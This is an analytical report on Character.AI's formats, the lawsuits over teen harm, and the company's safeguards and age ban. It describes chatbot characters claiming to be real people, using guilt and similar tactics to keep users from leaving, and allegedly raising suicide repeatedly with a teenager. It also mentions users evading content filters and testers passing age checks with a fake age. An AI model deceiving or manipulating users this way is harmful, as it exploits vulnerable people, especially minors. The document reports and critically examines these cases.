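The company now supplied the plot and characters, a large change for a service whose founders had wanted users to invent both. Viewers had no say in what happened in an episode and could take part only by chatting after it ended. A whole season lasted less than 20 minutes, but the chats had no fixed end. The company said its studio would learn from the chats which characters and stories people wanted to spend more time with. It hoped eventually to give users tools for making their own microdramas.

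### How much people used the newer formats

The company published early figures for voice calls, but it does not appear to have published usage figures for group chat, AvatarFX, Scenes, Streams, Feed, Stories or Series. Without them, it is impossible to say whether teenagers adopted Stories or whether many viewers of a microdrama stayed to chat.

In September 2026 the company introduced a cheaper subscription, "(c.ai) lite", at $4.99 a month. *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* lists its benefits as a daily allowance of messages on the premium chat styles, extra pinned memories, fewer advertisements, shorter slowdowns at busy times, and the option to change the wallpaper and the colours of the speech bubbles. The list does not mention video, Streams, Stories or Series, which suggests that three years after the first group chat, the company still expected people to pay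 mainly for better conversations with characters.

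## Design choices, heavy use and emotional attachment

People paid for open-ended chat on Character.AI, and critics blamed it for harm. They argue that users stay for hours and become attached because the characters talk like people, stay in role and are available at any hour, and because the conversation never has to end. They also argue that the company makes money from this. Each step in the argument needs its own evidence, since characters that talk like people might not make anyone stay longer, and people could stay for hours without coming to harm.

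### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. In her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), she alleges that her son started using the service in April 2023, just after he turned 14, and that by early summer he had withdrawn from his family and quit a school basketball team. When his parents took his phone away, he searched for old devices to keep using the service. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them.

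In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the order does not establish whether Garcia's account is accurate. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what characters say, as it protects video games, and that Character.AI is a service and not a product. Conway was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech. She ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks or human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

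Garcia and the other families settled in January 2026, before any trial, so no court decided in their cases whether the design was defective. That month Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. The complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026), also describes the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents had sued in September 2025. The claims in both complaints are allegations and need support from other evidence.

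### Characters that talk like people

Garcia objected to small details of the chat. Before a reply arrives, the app shows three dots, as messaging apps do when a person is typing. Characters stammer and write "Uhm" and "Heh", and many insist that they are real people when asked. Garcia argued that none of this was necessary and that the company chose it because it was more lucrative. Coleman made a similar objection and quoted a help page where the company told users that characters were good at "pretending to be real".

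The dots and the stammering are weak evidence of a plan to deceive. The app had to show something during the few seconds before a reply began, though a plain progress bar would have worked. A model trained on human dialogue will write "uhm" without being programmed to. The claim to be real is more serious because it contradicts the notice in the same chat. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a review by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. The review warned that this could confuse users and lead to unhealthy attachments.

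It makes sense for characters to stay in role, because nobody could play a scene with Alice the Bully if she kept explaining that she was a language model. But a human role-player can notice when the other person has stopped playing, while a model that is continuing a script can easily treat a sincere statement as part of the plot. Garcia alleges that after her son told a character about suicidal thoughts, it repeatedly brought the subject up.

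It is less clear that attached users believed the characters were real. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied posts from the largest Reddit forum about the service. One user was upset by a character who professed love and promised to find them in the real world. The user knew he wasn't real and wished he were. Another user's characters kept calling them an AI until they added a note to their persona saying the user had blood and bones. If people can become attached while knowing they are talking to an AI, a clearer notice will not prevent attachment.

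### Always available and hard to leave

Characters are available at any hour, and the company also prompted users by email to come back. Kieserman and colleagues report that one Reddit user described coping well around friends and family but not being able to be with them all the time. Garcia objected that the service was free and had no barriers for children, and that the company emailed her son about it several times. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) also describes emails in which new characters invited users to chat.

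Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that the company had designed its chatbots to flatter children, encourage long conversations and use a "sophisticated memory". The claim about memory is the weakest, since users complained for years that characters forgot things.

In an open-ended chat, users must decide when to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the company's co-founder) and colleagues examined 1,200 replies that six companion apps gave to goodbye messages. They looked for tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving. Character.AI's characters used one of these tactics about a quarter of the time. Two other apps did so more than half the time, and a wellness app called Flourish never did.

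The researchers then tested the same tactics on American adults in controlled chats, where the most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is the strongest evidence that a feature of the conversation makes people stay longer, because the experiments compared people who received such replies with people who didn't. However, they measured what happened after a single goodbye, not over months of use. The audit also doesn't show that Character.AI wanted its characters to behave this way. A model trained on many love stories may simply have learned from them that lovers dislike goodbyes. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can prevent this behavior.

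### How long people stayed

Blake and colleagues cite a company figure of 75 minutes a day for the average user, and elsewhere cite Shazeer's figure of about two hours. Neither figure can hold for everyone who used the service. Coleman's complaint lists more than 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month, which works out to only about 100 minutes per person per month. Roughly 900,000 people chatting for 75 minutes every day would account for all 2 billion minutes.

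The higher figures probably count only the days when people used the service. If so, a fairly small share of users did most of the chatting, though even a small share of 20 million is many people. The company's records could show whether this is right, but the public version of Kentucky's complaint has blacked-out passages where it discusses minors' use.

Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts about chatbots, including 830 gathered because users were discussing "addiction". Several people shared screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. Others said they had lost sleep or skipped classes. One person who averaged almost seven hours a day had hoped to feel less lonely but ended up lonelier. Another was grateful that chatting had drawn them away from addictions that did real damage.

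These posts show that some people felt unable to stop, but not how many, because the researchers searched for posts on the subject and the people who wrote them had volunteered their stories. "Addiction" was the users' own word, not a diagnosis.

### Attachment and well-being

Ma and colleagues tried to quantify emotional attachment by collecting 22,374 highly ranked posts, with their replies, from October 2022 to March 2025 and using a language model to sort them by theme. The model placed 4,432 posts, about a fifth, under emotional attachment.

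That figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked 400 posts, the model had marked 74 as about users' emotions, while human readers marked 33. The category also mixes good experiences with bad ones. One user said a character had got them through a very dark time, and another was failing school after chatting in class. A third was sobbing because a creator had deleted the account that held their favourite character, and all their stories with it.

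*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users about their well-being, 244 of whom also donated logs of a total of 4,363 chat sessions. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. These users tended to report lower well-being, particularly if they chatted intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people.

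This fits the critics' account, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy people were more likely to seek out a chatbot. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show which explanation is true, and both may be. The people who donated their chats may also differ from those who preferred to keep theirs private.

The critics' case is mainly about teenagers. Coleman cites an American Psychological Association advisory warning that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of the company's official server on Discord, a chat platform, and found that half were aged 13 to 17. Most were female or non-binary, and 59% had made characters of their own. The researchers sorted these young people's use into three kinds: managing their feelings, experimenting creatively and working out who they were.

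The study shows that many of the most enthusiastic users were minors, and that they were doing more than looking for a friend. It does not show how old users were in general, because people who join a product's Discord server are among its most enthusiastic users. Blake and colleagues warn that adults studying chat logs may mistake a teenager's joke for distress.

### Who makes the characters possessive

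Many characters are written to be clingy. Kieserman and colleagues read the text that creators had written for two groups of English-language characters: 1,468 of the most popular, chosen by likes and interactions, and 1,000 picked at random from the researchers' whole collection. One popular character was clingy, flirtatious and ready to kill for the user. The creators' text set up or hinted at an intimate relationship for 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones. It described an obsessive or controlling attachment for 18% and 9%, and involved violence or abuse for 22% and 12%.

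Like the greetings that Lee and Joseph studied, these percentages show what creators wrote, not how the model then behaved.

They also support a different explanation from the critics'. Jealous, dangerous heroes are a staple of romance fiction, so the company did not need to invent them. Kieserman and colleagues conclude that users mostly wanted intimate role-play and stories, and that the most popular characters set up a particular scene instead of a lasting partnership. Some people used the service for practice. One user in Ma and colleagues' study was learning to write natural dialogue, and another tried out male pronouns with characters before realising he was trans.

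But fiction and companionship are hard to separate. In the same study, the most common motive was to have relationships that users lacked in life, which appeared in 2,997 posts, compared with 1,701 for taking part in fan fiction. One user reported having a pirate husband, two vampire husbands and a Viking husband, who were plainly characters in a story, though the user may also have been fond of them.

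The company also shaped much of how these characters behaved. Its model wrote everything a character said after the greeting, and the company chose which characters to feature and set the filters and default settings. Garcia alleges that the model could override a creator's instructions, so a character told not to be sexual might be sexual anyway. Creators could not read other people's chats with their characters, so they could not tell when one went wrong. Coleman adds that the company created some characters itself to meet demand.

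Obsessive characters were twice as common in the popular group as in the random one. Users evidently liked them, but the company also influenced users' choices by deciding which characters to show them. Separating users' preferences from the effect of the ranking would require changing the ranking for some users and seeing what they chose. The company could have run that experiment, but it does not appear to have published one.

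### Whether the company profited

The company did not make money directly from heavy use. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* itself puts the running costs at $30 million a month and the number of subscribers at about 139,000. At $9.99 each, subscriptions would have brought in less than $1.4 million a month. To break even, the company would have had to charge each subscriber about $215 a month. Every reply used computing power, so a free user who chatted all night added to the losses.

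Garcia argues that the return came in other ways, because conversations supplied data for training the models and a popular product made the founders more valuable to a large technology company. She values the August 2024 deal with Google at $2.7 billion. This version of the argument is more convincing, because investors and buyers will pay for a large, devoted audience long before it produces a profit. By 2026 the service also carried advertising, which gave the company a more direct reason to want long sessions. The company's bankruptcy does not show that these incentives were absent.

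### Safeguards and the under-18 ban

The company told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". It announced one set of changes on the day Garcia sued, and others followed over the next 13 months.

| Announced | Change | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A pop-up with a suicide-prevention line when users typed certain phrases; a notice after an hour-long session | All users |
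| December 2024 | A separate, more cautious model; fewer characters to choose from; no publishing of characters | Under-18s |
| December 2024 | A more prominent notice that characters are not real people | All users |
| March 2025 | Reports for parents on time spent and favourite characters, but not on what the chats contained | Under-18s |
| October 2025 | A daily time limit, then an end to open-ended chat by 25 November | Under-18s |

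The early changes dealt mainly with what characters said and what users knew. The hourly notice addressed long use, but users could read it and keep typing. The company does not appear to have published figures on whether the notice shortened sessions.

Kieserman and colleagues found far more complaints on Reddit about too little sexual content than about too much. The platform's filters sometimes cut replies off halfway or blocked a cuddle, and users shared ways to get around them. Other users complained that characters made advances they hadn't asked for, even in scenes between parents and children. The filters therefore disrupted some harmless stories and missed some of the content they were meant to block. Kieserman and colleagues warn that heavy restrictions might also send people to less regulated sites.

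Until late 2025 the company took users' word for their age, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 avoided all the safeguards for teenagers. A Futurism reporter found that even a child who gave their real age could escape the parental reports by changing the email address on the account.

Ending open-ended chat went further than any filter because it removed the format itself, and the change came with new technology for estimating users' ages. According to Kentucky Attorney General Coleman's complaint, *60 Minutes* tested the service after the company announced the change, and researchers still got in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message to keep chatting. He does not say whether they did this before or after the 25 November deadline. A few successful attempts show that the checks could fail, but not how often they did. Coleman also alleges that ways around the checks are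 widely known and that Stories still showed teenagers explicit relationships and violence.

Even if the ban worked as intended, many of the young people on the Discord server lost the main way of playing the characters and stories they were writing.

The ban changed nothing for adults. Their characters still stayed in role and answered at any hour, and the company had the same reasons to want long conversations. Someone who had grown dependent on a character at 17 could go back to it at 18. Coleman also objected that the company had made its changes voluntarily and could reverse them at any time. By December 2026, a new owner was about to take over the company and would decide whether to keep them.
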